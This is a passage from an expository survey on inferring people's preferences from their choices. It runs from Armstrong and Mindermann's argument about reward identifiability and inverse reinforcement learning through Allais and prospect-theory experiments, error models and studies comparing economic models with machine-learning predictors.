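One weak point in the argument is that program length depends on the programming language. The sensible explanation would be the shortest in a language that had a one-letter name for it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like adding a minus sign are short. This seems fair, because someone would already have to know the sensible explanation to design a language with such a short name for it.

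They argue, but did not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the odd ones. Their reason is that someone has to decide which parts of behaviour are mistakes, and these decisions contain a lot of information that isn't in the behaviour. People disagree about what counts as a mistake, even in simple gambles. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. If a short definition of a mistake existed, the sensible explanation might be nearly as simple as the odd ones. An observer would still have no reason to prefer it to the version with the minus signs, so that part of the argument doesn't depend on how complex human judgement is.

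Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still allows at least the first odd explanation. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out all three, but an observer could then use one odd explanation in half of the states and another in the rest.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People do infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable preference or an approximately rational choice. The softmax rule is a strong assumption of this kind. It rules out the driver who always picks the worst plan, but also most of the biases psychologists have documented.

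Psychology is one source of weaker assumptions. Becker and some cognitive scientists have supposed that people do the best they can with limited time and memory, which would restrict the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that researchers could apply this idea in practice. They also object that if evolution shaped how people cope with these limits, the approach has to assume that human goals roughly match what evolution selects for, and they reject that assumption.

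We could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have decided from his confident manner that he holds the better hand. She makes the same call in both cases, although the two rewards are exact opposites in this situation. If we could see that her reasoning used only the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which part of her reasoning was about the cards, and identifying that in a human brain is a hard problem in itself.

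Advertising raises the same difficulty. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, the advertisement may have changed what they want, or it may have led them to act against what they want. Both accounts fit the person's purchases before and after the advertisement, but the advertiser served the customer well under the first and badly under the second.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method that needs only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result, rather than a full account of how people choose. The method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. At the fork, turning left is 4 units better than turning right under the true reward and 4 units worse under its negative. If the observer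 is sure that a driver who always turns left loses at most 1 unit, the observer can rule out the negative reward.

Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues proved that under some conditions the set shrinks to the rewards that make the ideal behaviour optimal, even if nobody in the data behaves ideally. They also constructed cases in which a method based on the softmax rule picks a reward that stays wrong by a fixed amount, even as their own method becomes more accurate. But the set always includes a reward that is the same for every action in every state, since nobody can fall short under it, so they need a further rule for choosing a useful reward. Their method also needs a source for the limits. A teacher who knows the task can often judge how far a student is from doing it perfectly, but it is much harder to judge how far a stranger falls short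 of their own goals before knowing what those goals are.

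## Laboratory experiments on choice

Laboratory experiments can test assumptions about how people turn preferences into choices, because the experimenter controls much of what a field observer has to guess. The experimenter can tell people the exact payoffs and probabilities of each option, and ask them about many versions of the same options. The results help show whether departures from maximisation are random, as under the softmax rule, or predictable in direction.

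### The Allais problem

The French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous test in 1953. It consists of two choices between lotteries, with prizes in francs.

| Question | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: 100 million for certain | B: 500 million with probability 0.10, 100 million with probability 0.89, nothing with probability 0.01 |
| Second | C: 100 million with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing | D: 500 million with probability 0.10, otherwise nothing |

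Many people choose A in the first question, which avoids the 1 percent chance of ending up with nothing. In the second question, chances of 10 and 11 percent look much the same, and many of the same people choose D for its larger prize.

No expected utility maximiser can prefer both A and D. Set the utility of nothing at 0. Preferring A to B means that

U(100) > 0.10 × U(500) + 0.89 × U(100), so 0.11 × U(100) > 0.10 × U(500)

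and preferring D to C means that

0.10 × U(500) > 0.11 × U(100)

These choices violate the independence axiom, under which a part that two lotteries share shouldn't affect the choice between them. A and B both include an 89 percent chance of 100 million, and replacing it with an 89 percent chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D.

Adding softmax noise doesn't help much. The gap in expected utility between A and B is 0.11 × U(100) − 0.10 × U(500), the same as the gap between C and D. A person with the same noise scale σ in both questions therefore chooses A over B and C over D with the same probability, p. If the errors in the two questions are independent, the person chooses A and then D with probability p(1 − p), and B and then C with the same probability. Random error should therefore produce both reversals equally often, each at most 25 percent of the time. This holds for every individual,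 so it also holds for a group of people with different utility functions.

Perhaps σ is smaller in the first question, because a certain prize is easy to judge. The two reversals can then differ in frequency. But if everyone shares one utility function, the safer option is either better in both questions or worse in both, so a majority for A still implies a majority for C. Whatever people's utility functions are, anyone who chooses both A and D has picked the worse option in one of the questions, so under the softmax rule people choose that pair at most half the time.

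### How robust the effect is

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the effect fragile. People chose the combination A and D about three times as often as B and C when prizes were hypothetical, but slightly less often when the money was real. The experiments below, all taken from their paper, show how much the results vary. Prizes are in 2010 dollars.

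| Top prize and design | People | Chose A and D | Chose B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.8 million, hypothetical | 236 | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| $8.8 million, hypothetical, described in three steps | 212 | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| $5.7 million, hypothetical, Dutch public | 401 | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| $28, real, Dutch public | 524 | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| $28, real, Dutch students in a laboratory | 74 | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| $23, real, different probabilities | 155 | 3.2% | 56.2% |

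The first two rows come from a 1989 study by John Conlisk. The second group saw the lotteries as a sequence of draws instead of a single list of probabilities, and the Allais pattern disappeared. A preference that depends only on prizes and their probabilities can't explain this, since neither changed.

The last row, a 2016 study by Baillon and colleagues, shows a strong effect in the opposite direction. In Allais's first question, moving from A to B shifts 11 percentage points of probability away from the middle prize, 10 to the top prize and only 1 to nothing. Baillon and colleagues shifted 20 points to the top prize and 25 to nothing. In other experiments that split the shifted probability roughly evenly, more people have also tended to choose B and C than A and D.

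The Allais pattern is fragile, but the data still conflict with the softmax rule, which predicts equal numbers of both reversals in every row and therefore at most half of people making either one. In one experiment with hypothetical prizes, 62.7 percent of 102 people chose A and D. This is the highest figure in the collection, so luck may account for some of the excess. Departures from the rule are systematic within a given design, but someone who learned their direction from one design would have predicted the wrong direction in another.

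### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. It changes expected utility in three ways:

- A **value function** v measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, instead of total wealth. Each further dollar matters less as the gain or loss gets larger.
- **Loss aversion** makes the value function steeper for losses. Someone who gives losses twice the weight of gains will refuse an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10.
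- **Probability weighting** replaces probabilities with decision weights. People act as if small chances were larger than they are and large chances smaller.

In the 1992 version, the weights for gains depend on the chance of getting at least a given amount. On the curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, a chance of 0.10 has a weight of 0.186, 0.11 has 0.195 and 0.99 has 0.912, while certainty has a weight of 1. Consider someone who values 500 million at 1.3 times as much as 100 million. If 100 million has a value of 1, the four lotteries are worth

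A: 1

B: 0.186 × 1.3 + (0.912 − 0.186) × 1 = 0.97

C: 0.195 × 1 = 0.20

D: 0.186 × 1.3 = 0.24

This person chooses A and D. Raising the chance of a prize from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.088 to its weight, about ten times as much as raising the chance from 0.10 to 0.11. If the person used the probabilities themselves as weights, B would be worth 1.02, and the person would choose B and D.

Probability weighting also predicts that people will pay more than $2.50 for a 10 percent chance of $25 and less than $22.50 for a 90 percent chance. The pattern reverses for losses, so people pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of losing and gamble to avoid a likely loss. Tversky and Kahneman called this the fourfold pattern.

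Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages the 20 choices between pairs of options on which the 1979 article was based. They kept the original method and adjusted only the currencies. The results replicated for 94 percent of the items, though some effects were weaker. They also replicated for 12 of the 13 comparisons on which Kahneman and Tversky based their argument. The original answers are therefore very unlikely to have been due to chance or peculiar to one culture.

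But the original questions were hypothetical, so the replication doesn't show what people do when the money is real. One of the original findings was that people avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses. Blavatskyy and colleagues mention a 2008 study by Laury and Holt in which this was no longer the most common pattern when payments were real.

### Comparing theories that include errors

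Counting violations doesn't show which theory describes people best, because every theory needs some allowance for error. David Harless and Colin Camerer addressed this in 1994 with a simple error model. Each person has true preferences consistent with the theory, but on every question has the same small probability of choosing the option they don't prefer. A theory fails if choice patterns inconsistent with it are too common for these errors to explain.

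They applied this to 23 data sets containing several thousand choices. Which theory was best depended on how much simplicity someone was willing to give up for a closer fit, and expected utility and prospect theory were both among the leading candidates. Expected utility did well when the two lotteries in a pair had the same possible prizes and badly when they didn't. The possible prizes differ in Allais's first question, where A can pay only 100 million while B can also pay 500 million or nothing.

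The same year, John Hey and Chris Orme asked 80 people 100 questions on each of two occasions and estimated a separate model for each person. The models added a normally distributed error to the difference in value between the options, so they predicted more mistakes when the options were close in value, much as the softmax rule does. For many people, the more complicated theories fitted no better than expected utility. Hey and Orme concluded that expected utility plus noise was a reasonable approximation and that economists should spend more time studying the noise.

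In one error model, people slip equally often in every question, so a mistake is as likely when one option is far better as when the two are nearly equal. In another, errors depend on the difference in value between the options, so anything that shrinks the difference makes mistakes more common, which can look like a change in preference.

### Noise that looks like a preference

Allais devised a second problem, now called the common-ratio problem. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, the first choice is between $3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $4,000. The second is between a 25 percent chance of $3,000 and a 20 percent chance of $4,000. Dividing both chances by four shouldn't change an expected utility maximiser's choice, yet people often take the certain $3,000 in the first choice and the 20 percent chance of $4,000 in the second.

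Dividing the chances by four divides the difference in expected utility by four. Suppose everyone prefers the safer option by 2σ in the first question and therefore by 0.5σ in the second. Under the softmax rule, 88 percent choose the safer option in the first question and 62 percent in the second. A third of the group switch from safe to risky, while only 7 percent switch the other way. A researcher who counted reversals would see strong evidence against expected utility, even though everyone in the group follows it apart from random error. If the error rate were constant, as in Harless and Camerer's model, both reversals would be equally common.

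When people's preferences differ, noise can even change which option the majority chooses. Suppose that in the first question 70 percent of a group prefer the safer option by 1.5σ and 30 percent prefer the riskier one by 8σ. The safer option is then chosen by 57 percent in the first question but only 45 percent in the second, because people with a mild preference for safety become almost indifferent, while those with a strong preference for risk mostly keep choosing the riskier option.

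McGranaghan and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, avoided this problem by asking people for amounts instead of choices. With the lotteries above, people would name the sure amount that is as good as an 80 percent chance of $4,000 in one task. In the other, they would name the prize for which a 25 percent chance is as good as a 20 percent chance of $4,000. Under expected utility, both answers have a utility of 0.8 × U(4,000), so they should be the same. If people's answers are as likely to be too high as too low, the errors cancel out in the average. In an online experiment with 900 people, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic preference of the kind the common-ratio effect suggests.

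Even without an average effect, some people may have such a preference and others its opposite. Still, much of the earlier evidence may be due to noise. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reviewed 143 experimental designs from 39 articles and found the effect more often when the experimenter scaled the chances down further. Softmax noise would produce this too, because a smaller difference between the options makes mistakes more likely.

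The argument is weaker for Allais's first problem, because the difference in expected utility is the same in both questions. Noise can then make one reversal more common than the other only if something else, such as a guaranteed prize, makes one question easier.

### Errors that lean towards the middle

Noise can also produce a bias when people know that they are unsure. In their 2023 article *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people what a lottery was worth to them, and then how certain they were that their answer was close to its true value to them. Less certain people's answers responded less to the probabilities. Making the problems more complex increased people's uncertainty and had the same effect on their answers.

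A person who is unsure what a lottery is worth might start from a middling answer and adjust only part of the way to the expected value. If the lottery pays $25 or nothing, and they start at $12.50 and go 80 percent of the way, they will value a 10 percent chance of winning at $4.50 instead of $2.50, and a 90 percent chance at $20.50 instead of $22.50. This looks just like probability weighting, although the person has no special attitude to small or large chances. The costly attention model can produce a similar pull towards prior beliefs, but the plain softmax rule does not.

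Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to separate errors from attitudes to risk by removing the risk. He described each lottery as a set of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 each and 10 empty. In the lottery task, a computer opened one box at random and paid its contents. In the "mirror" task, the person received the average of all 100 boxes, which in this example is $22.50 for certain, so valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake.

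The main experiment had 184 participants, and there were 673 across all the experiments. Their mistakes about the mirrors resembled the fourfold pattern and were about as large as their departures from expected value with real lotteries. They also seemed loss-averse in mirror tasks where they couldn't lose money. Those who departed most from expected value with mirrors tended to do so with lotteries too. Oprea concluded that these anomalies are largely mistakes caused by the difficulty of the task, and that economists shouldn't treat them as preferences when judging whether a public policy makes people better off.

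Banki and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and blamed the results on a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the participants had made errors on comprehension questions about the instructions. Their answers were very noisy, and they chose plainly worse options five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. Someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will give $12.50 on average, which is too high for a 10 percent chance of $25 and too low for a 90 percent chance. Confused people will do this with both lotteries and mirrors, which creates a correlation between their valuations of the two. Banki and colleagues found that participants who probably understood the task valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

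A further critique, *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55 percent of people in the mirror task valued 90 boxes of $25 less than 10 boxes of $25. It is hard to believe they understood the question. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected that the original article doesn't explain how complexity would lead to the same predictions as prospect theory.

Oprea replied that the critics' use of medians hid an important pattern. After he removed people who made errors on the instruction questions, the remaining mistakes about mirrors still leaned strongly in the direction of prospect theory. He also denied setting out to replace prospect theory, which he considers a description whose meaning has always been unclear.

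The comprehension test probably selects people who are better at arithmetic as well as people who read the instructions carefully. Either trait would reduce mistakes about mirrors, so the good performance of those who pass doesn't show that complexity has no effect on others. But if those who pass value mirrors correctly and still depart from expected value with lotteries, something about risk itself must matter to them. There is good evidence that errors can imitate probability weighting, but it is much less certain that they account for most of it.

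The answer matters for prediction. If someone pays too little for a 90 percent chance of winning because they dislike the remaining risk, they should keep doing so however an experimenter describes the lottery. If they just find the calculation hard, a clearer description or some practice could change their behaviour without changing what they want.

### Choices that people would take back

Another way to tell a mistake from a preference is to show people their choices and ask whether they want to change them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted various rules to make choices for them. One rule was transitivity, under which anyone who picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. About 85 percent accepted each rule. Only about 10 percent accepted the opposite rules, so people weren't just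 agreeing to everything.

The participants then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. Accepting a rule made no detectable difference to whether people followed it. Finally, the participants saw each case where their choices broke a rule they had accepted, and they could change the choices, give up the rule or leave both unchanged.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
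|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Removing an option you rejected doesn't change your choice | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Changing an outcome that both lotteries share doesn't reverse your choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Prefer a lottery with better chances throughout | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

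Overall, people changed their choices in 47 percent of cases and gave up the rule in 13 percent. Nielsen and Rehbeck took this as evidence that many violations are mistakes, though they did not claim that all of them are.

The support is weakest for independence, the axiom that Allais's problem tests. In an online study of 500 people, participants who had accepted independence changed their choices to fit it in 31 percent of conflicts, the same rate at which those who had accepted its opposite changed their choices to fit that. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data in *Reconsidering mistakes*, allowing for the same person often appearing several times. They found that people revised their choices to fit a rule significantly more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule about removing a rejected option. Their new experiment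 with 451 people confirmed the result for removed options, although the effects were smaller. They suggest that violations of the more complicated rules are hard to recognise even with an explanation.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, thought that the original design made the rules look too attractive. They dropped the opposite rules, which were absurd and might have made the sensible ones more appealing. They also let people revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule they had accepted, and used lotteries for which someone might have a reason to break a rule. One of their choices was between these two options:

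| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 percent chance of €30, but the first gives a 42 percent chance of €9 and the second only 38 percent. The first is therefore better by any measure based only on prizes and their probabilities. But someone who chooses it will learn that they missed €30 if the last column comes up, so people might choose the second lottery to avoid that regret.

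In this experiment, about 70 percent of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly interpret were intentional. They could classify almost half of the participants, and of these, 24 percent never broke a rule, 24 percent broke rules only by mistake and 52 percent broke at least one rule on purpose. They didn't test independence. Their result seems to differ from Nielsen and Rehbeck's partly because people who are shown a rule when they reconsider have a reason to follow it, while people who are shown a prize they missed have a reason not to.

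### What small stakes can show

Most of these experiments paid people little. Nielsen and Rehbeck's lotteries had prizes of up to $30, and Oprea's online participants had a 20 percent chance of being paid for one of their choices. Experiments with small payments can be enough to reject a theory meant to cover all choices, and to compare error models under controlled conditions. They provide less evidence about how people choose when a lot is at stake.

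Nearly all Allais experiments with prizes in the millions were hypothetical, and most of those with real prizes offered less than about $100, so it is hard to separate the effect of prize size from the effect of real payment. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimated that the Allais pattern becomes more common as prizes grow, including when the money is real. They concluded that people may be more likely to show it in the rare real decisions where stakes are high. If so, experiments with small payments would understate how often people violate expected utility theory in those decisions.

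Estimates of risk aversion from small stakes can also give absurd predictions for large ones. Matthew Rabin showed this in 2000 for people who maximise the expected utility of their total wealth. Suppose someone with a smoothly flattening utility function would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were. Gaining $110 must then matter less to them than losing $100, so the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least an eleventh each time their wealth rises by $210. By the time they are $10,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth only about 1 percent of what it was. Nobody is that risk-averse in large decisions. People do avoid small risks in laboratories, so an economist can't simply use a utility function estimated from a €25 lottery to predict how someone will choose a pension.

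Consistency may carry over better. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch population. Each person divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, and points often cost more in one account than the other. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 decisions and paid out one of its two accounts, each equally likely, at 25 cents a point.

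The experimenters measured how far people's choices departed from GARP, which rules out cycles in revealed preference. Suppose someone can have up to 100 points in the first account or 50 in the second, and chooses 20 and 40. When the limits are swapped, the person chooses 40 and 20. Both times, the other pair would have used only 80 percent of the budget, so each choice implies a preference for the chosen pair over the other, and the two choices contradict each other. Cutting both budgets by 20 percent removes the contradiction, so the person scores 0.8, where 1 is perfectly consistent.

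The Dutch participants scored 0.881 on average. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier version, even though their test was harder because it had 50 budgets. Since the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, putting more points in the more expensive one was also a mistake. When Choi and colleagues counted these mistakes as well, the Dutch average fell to 0.733. The Dutch participants' choices were much less consistent than those of Andreoni and Miller's students, almost all of whom passed a similar test when dividing money with another person.

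Among households with similar current income, education and family structure, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15 to 19 percent more wealth. The main estimate used 517 households and was fairly imprecise, but it changed little when Choi and colleagues also controlled for earlier income in the households that had reported it. They interpret the correlation as a sign that some people are better at making decisions in general. How people divide a few euros in an experiment can therefore reveal something about their finances. However, the correlation doesn't establish that consistency makes people richer, and a consistency score alone doesn't predict what anyone will choose.

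## Tests of prediction in new populations and tasks

A theory that fails laboratory tests of its axioms may still forecast better than its rivals, and Friedman argued that theories should be judged by their forecasts. Researchers used to compare expected utility only with other theories of choice, but they now also compare it with machine-learning programs that search the data for patterns without using a theory of choice.

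Which model predicts best depends on how much the test differs from the data used to fit the models. In an ordinary test, a researcher sets aside some of the data, fits a model to the rest and predicts the part set aside. The rule that the commuter drives on 73 percent of mornings would pass this test if none of the mornings had a toll. In a harder test, the researcher fits the model to one group of people or one set of questions and uses it to predict choices in another. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) calls a model's error in the new setting its transfer error.

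### Forty-four groups of people

Andrews and colleagues collected data on 44 groups of subjects from 14 earlier papers, with about 2,750 answers per group on average. One paper supplied 30 groups, each from a different country. Every question described a lottery with two possible prizes and asked what guaranteed amount would be just as good.

They compared four ways of predicting the answers. Expected utility had one adjustable number, for aversion to risk. Prospect theory, which weights probabilities and treats losses separately, had four adjustable numbers. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize is above $20, and predicts the average answer in each group. Kernel regression relies most on answers to similar lotteries. Researchers call methods like these last two black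 boxes because it is hard to say why they make a particular prediction.

Within a group, the black boxes did slightly better. Each beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one group and used it to predict another, for all 1,892 possible pairs. The table leaves out the best and worst 5 percent of results for each model.

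| Model | Error in the new group, in dollars | Error compared with refitting the model to the new group |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.00 to 1.30 times |
| Prospect theory | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.00 to 1.82 times |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 times |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.01 to 5.29 times |

The upper limits for the black boxes were about twice those for the economic models. The random forest still beat prospect theory in about 35 percent of the pairs, but it was rarely much better and sometimes much worse, with an error up to 33 times as large.

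These ranges can also serve as forecasts for a 45th group. If the new group comes from the same process as the other 44, each of the 45 was equally likely to be the unseen one. A pair of groups picked at random from the 45 excludes the unseen one with probability 43/45, so each range covers the error for a new pair with a probability of at least 0.9 × 43/45, or 86 percent. This holds however people choose, provided the new group resembles the old ones. Andrews and colleagues also considered new groups that differ systematically from the old ones, and prospect theory's worst-case upper limit was still lower than the random forest's.

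The forecasts put no upper bound on the errors in the remaining cases. In the worst pairs, expected utility and prospect theory were off by more than $22,000 and the random forest by more than $42,000, presumably because some group had valued lotteries with very large prizes.

### Old lotteries and new ones

Andrews and colleagues used the 30-country study, in which nearly every group had valued the same 28 lotteries, to test whether overfitting was the main reason the black boxes had done badly elsewhere. A flexible program can overfit by learning quirks of one group, such as a liking for prizes that contain the digit 8, that don't carry over to the next. If this were the main problem, the black boxes should have done badly in this study too, but the ranges of error in dollars were indistinguishable across all the models.

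They then divided the same data by lottery instead of by country, fitting each model to answers about one lottery and testing it on answers about another. Here the economic models were much better, by a wider margin than in the main comparison.

One of their examples shows why. Suppose the only training data are that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility can fit this by assuming enough risk aversion, and a decision tree can fit it by predicting $3 for every lottery. If people in another country value the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by a dollar. But suppose people value a new lottery at $11, and it pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise. Expected utility predicts nearly $11, while the tree still predicts $3, even though the lottery always pays at least $10.

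The choice of lotteries also explains much of the variation between pairs. In three of the groups, every question used the same prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the models were trained on data from one of these groups, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times in all other pairs.

The three groups make up 7 percent of the pairs, and the table excludes only the worst 5 percent, so these groups may explain much of the difference between the upper limits. Few economists would train a random forest on one pair of prizes and use it to predict the value of others. When Andrews and colleagues trained the models on three groups at once, the random forest's range narrowed considerably, but the economic models still did better. Theory seems to help most when the available data cover few of the situations that someone needs to predict.

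### Structure without rationality

Prospect theory transferred about as well as expected utility, even though people who behave as it predicts violate the independence axiom. The study therefore supports models with a suitable structure, whether or not they describe rational people. Both economic models assume that a lottery is worth more when its prizes are larger, and that its value lies between the two prizes. Neither assumption depends on the independence axiom. A random forest has to learn such regularities from examples.

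There is still a case for simpler models. Prospect theory's three extra parameters clearly improved its predictions within groups, but in new groups its errors in dollars were almost the same as expected utility's. For expected utility, the upper limit on error was 2.14 times the error of the best model that could have been fitted to the new group. For prospect theory, it was 2.62 times.

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, separates three qualities that a model may have. Portability is how well it transfers. Completeness is how much of the possible improvement over a naive guess it achieves:

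completeness = (error of naive guess − error of model) / (error of naive guess − lowest achievable error)

Restrictiveness measures how badly the model fits randomly generated answers. A model that scores 0 can fit any answers, so a good fit to real ones is no evidence for it.

Prospect theory is nearly complete in predicting the value of two-prize lotteries, but its restrictiveness there is only 0.28, so its good fit may largely reflect its flexibility. A flexible model can evidently still transfer well, and how it relates one lottery to another seems to matter more than how many patterns it rules out. Prospect theory is more restrictive for lotteries with more possible prizes, so a good fit there would be better evidence for it.

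A model's record also depends on which tasks researchers have studied. Liang describes work with Drew Fudenberg on a simple model of how people play games, in which each player chooses the best reply to an opponent who picks at random. The model predicted play in existing experiments very well. They then trained an algorithm to find games where the model would fail, and the model did predict badly when people played them. A version that allowed for risk aversion matched the black-box models on existing data and then predicted well in other games.

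### Contests between models

In a choice prediction contest, the organisers publish the results of some experiments and keep others secret until every team has submitted its model, so no one can adjust a theory after seeing the answers. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on a contest held in 2018. Teams received data on 210 choices between lotteries and had to predict how often people would pick each option in 60 new ones. The choices included versions of the Allais problem and other classic anomalies. Some had unknown probabilities, and people made each choice repeatedly, with feedback starting after the first few rounds.

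The organisers scored each model by its equivalent number of observations, which is how many people's choices someone would have to average to predict the next person's choice better than the model does. The winner, a hybrid that fed psychological theories into a machine-learning algorithm, scored 23.7. A purely psychological model came second with 22.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. The only one of the 20 entries that used no behavioural theory came 16th with 15.2.

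Both of the leading entries relied on BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a model that Ido Erev and colleagues had developed around an earlier contest in 2015. *Beyond analytic bounds* (Agassi and Plonsky, 2024) explains that, in the model, a person takes the difference between the two options' expected values, imagines a few possible outcomes of each option, and adds the average difference between those outcomes. The person imagines some outcomes according to the stated probabilities. For others, the person treats all prizes as equally likely, looks only at the worst prize, or considers only whether each option wins or loses. The model then adds a random error.

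For example, a person might choose between $3 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $4. The gamble's expected value is $0.20 higher. If the person imagines winning the $4 twice and then thinks of the worst case, the gamble is ahead by $1 in each of the first two cases and behind by $3 in the third. These differences average −$0.33. Adding the $0.20 gives −$0.13, so the person takes the certain $3 unless the random error reverses this. Someone who imagined winning all three times would probably gamble.

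BEAST thus includes a preference for the higher expected value, but unlike errors under the softmax rule, its errors can be biased in a direction that depends on the problem. Plonsky and colleagues compared it with other theories on the 48 test problems that had known probabilities, using only choices made before any feedback, which are the choices prospect theory was meant to explain. BEAST scored 15.2 and prospect theory 7.2. Without a random error term, prospect theory scored just under 1, which means it predicted about as well as observing one person's choice. In this test, adding the error term improved prospect theory far more than any of its psychological refinements could have done alone.

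Prospect theory had also lost in the 2015 competition. The organisers made sure the tasks included the patterns the theory was designed to capture, according to *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations*. Agassi and Plonsky report that the best of the three versions entered still had 1.87 times BEAST's error.

In *Logit neural-network utility*, Hsieh, Ke and colleagues (2025) found that standard prospect theory predicted the test choices in the 2018 data no better than expected utility did when both used the softmax rule. They built a small neural network that combines several expected utility functions with units for two known effects, the appeal of certainty and the different treatment of gains and losses. It predicted choices better than both theories, mainly on lotteries that mixed gains with losses. For lotteries with only gains or only losses, the network behaved much like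 expected utility with a bonus for likely wins. For mixed lotteries, people seemed to pay particular attention to how the chance of winning compared with the chance of losing.

### Why prospect theory wins other comparisons

In 2022 He, Analytis and Bhatia compared 58 models on 19 data sets, and a version of prospect theory came first. They left out BEAST because it has no formula for the probability of a choice, so researchers have to simulate it. Agassi and Plonsky repeated the comparison and added BEAST and a more flexible version, AdaBEAST. They dropped four data sets, three because of mislabelled questions and one because many questions appeared in both the training and the test data.

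Prospect theory still made the best predictions when the models had been fitted to other choices by the same people. AdaBEAST ranked fifth for lotteries that mixed gains and losses and tenth for those with only gains. The original BEAST predicted poorly for lotteries with only gains, mostly in experiments whose designers had picked questions to show how context changes people's choices.

The ranking changed when the models had to predict the choices of people they had no data on. In that test, BEAST and AdaBEAST were both in the top three for mixed lotteries, and neither differed significantly from prospect theory. AdaBEAST also beat all 58 other models on the only two data sets that consisted entirely of randomly selected questions, although in that case it had data on the people.

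The pattern comes from only two data sets, one of them from the article that introduced BEAST, a model Plonsky helped to develop. But it is plausible. Researchers who pick questions by hand tend to pick ones that bring out effects they already know, and theorists built prospect theory to fit such effects. A model with several adjustable numbers for each person also improves more when it is fitted to that person's earlier choices.

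AdaBEAST leaves out the comparison of expected values, and neither version distorts probabilities by a fixed curve as prospect theory does. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence about how people decide, since quite different processes can lead to similar choices.

### Thirteen thousand gambles

Theory may help only because experiments are small. Joshua Peterson and colleagues tested this in 2021 with choices13k, a data set of people's choices in over 13,000 pairs of gambles, collected through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. They trained several neural networks, starting with ones that had to obey a theory. As Liang explains, their "neural" expected utility model could learn any utility function, and their neural prospect theory could also learn any probability weighting. Neural prospect theory predicted slightly better. A network without these restrictions fit best.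 It allowed the effect of each prize to depend on everything else in the problem. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* describes the resulting theory as a mixture of earlier ones that varies with the details of each gamble.

*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such networks could predict the laboratory choices in the 2015 and 2018 contests. The table shows mean squared errors, multiplied by 100. An error of 1 means that the predicted share of people choosing an option was typically off by about 10 percentage points.

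| Model | 2015 laboratory choices | 2018 laboratory choices | Online choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Network trained on laboratory choices | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| The same network with added noise | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.53 |
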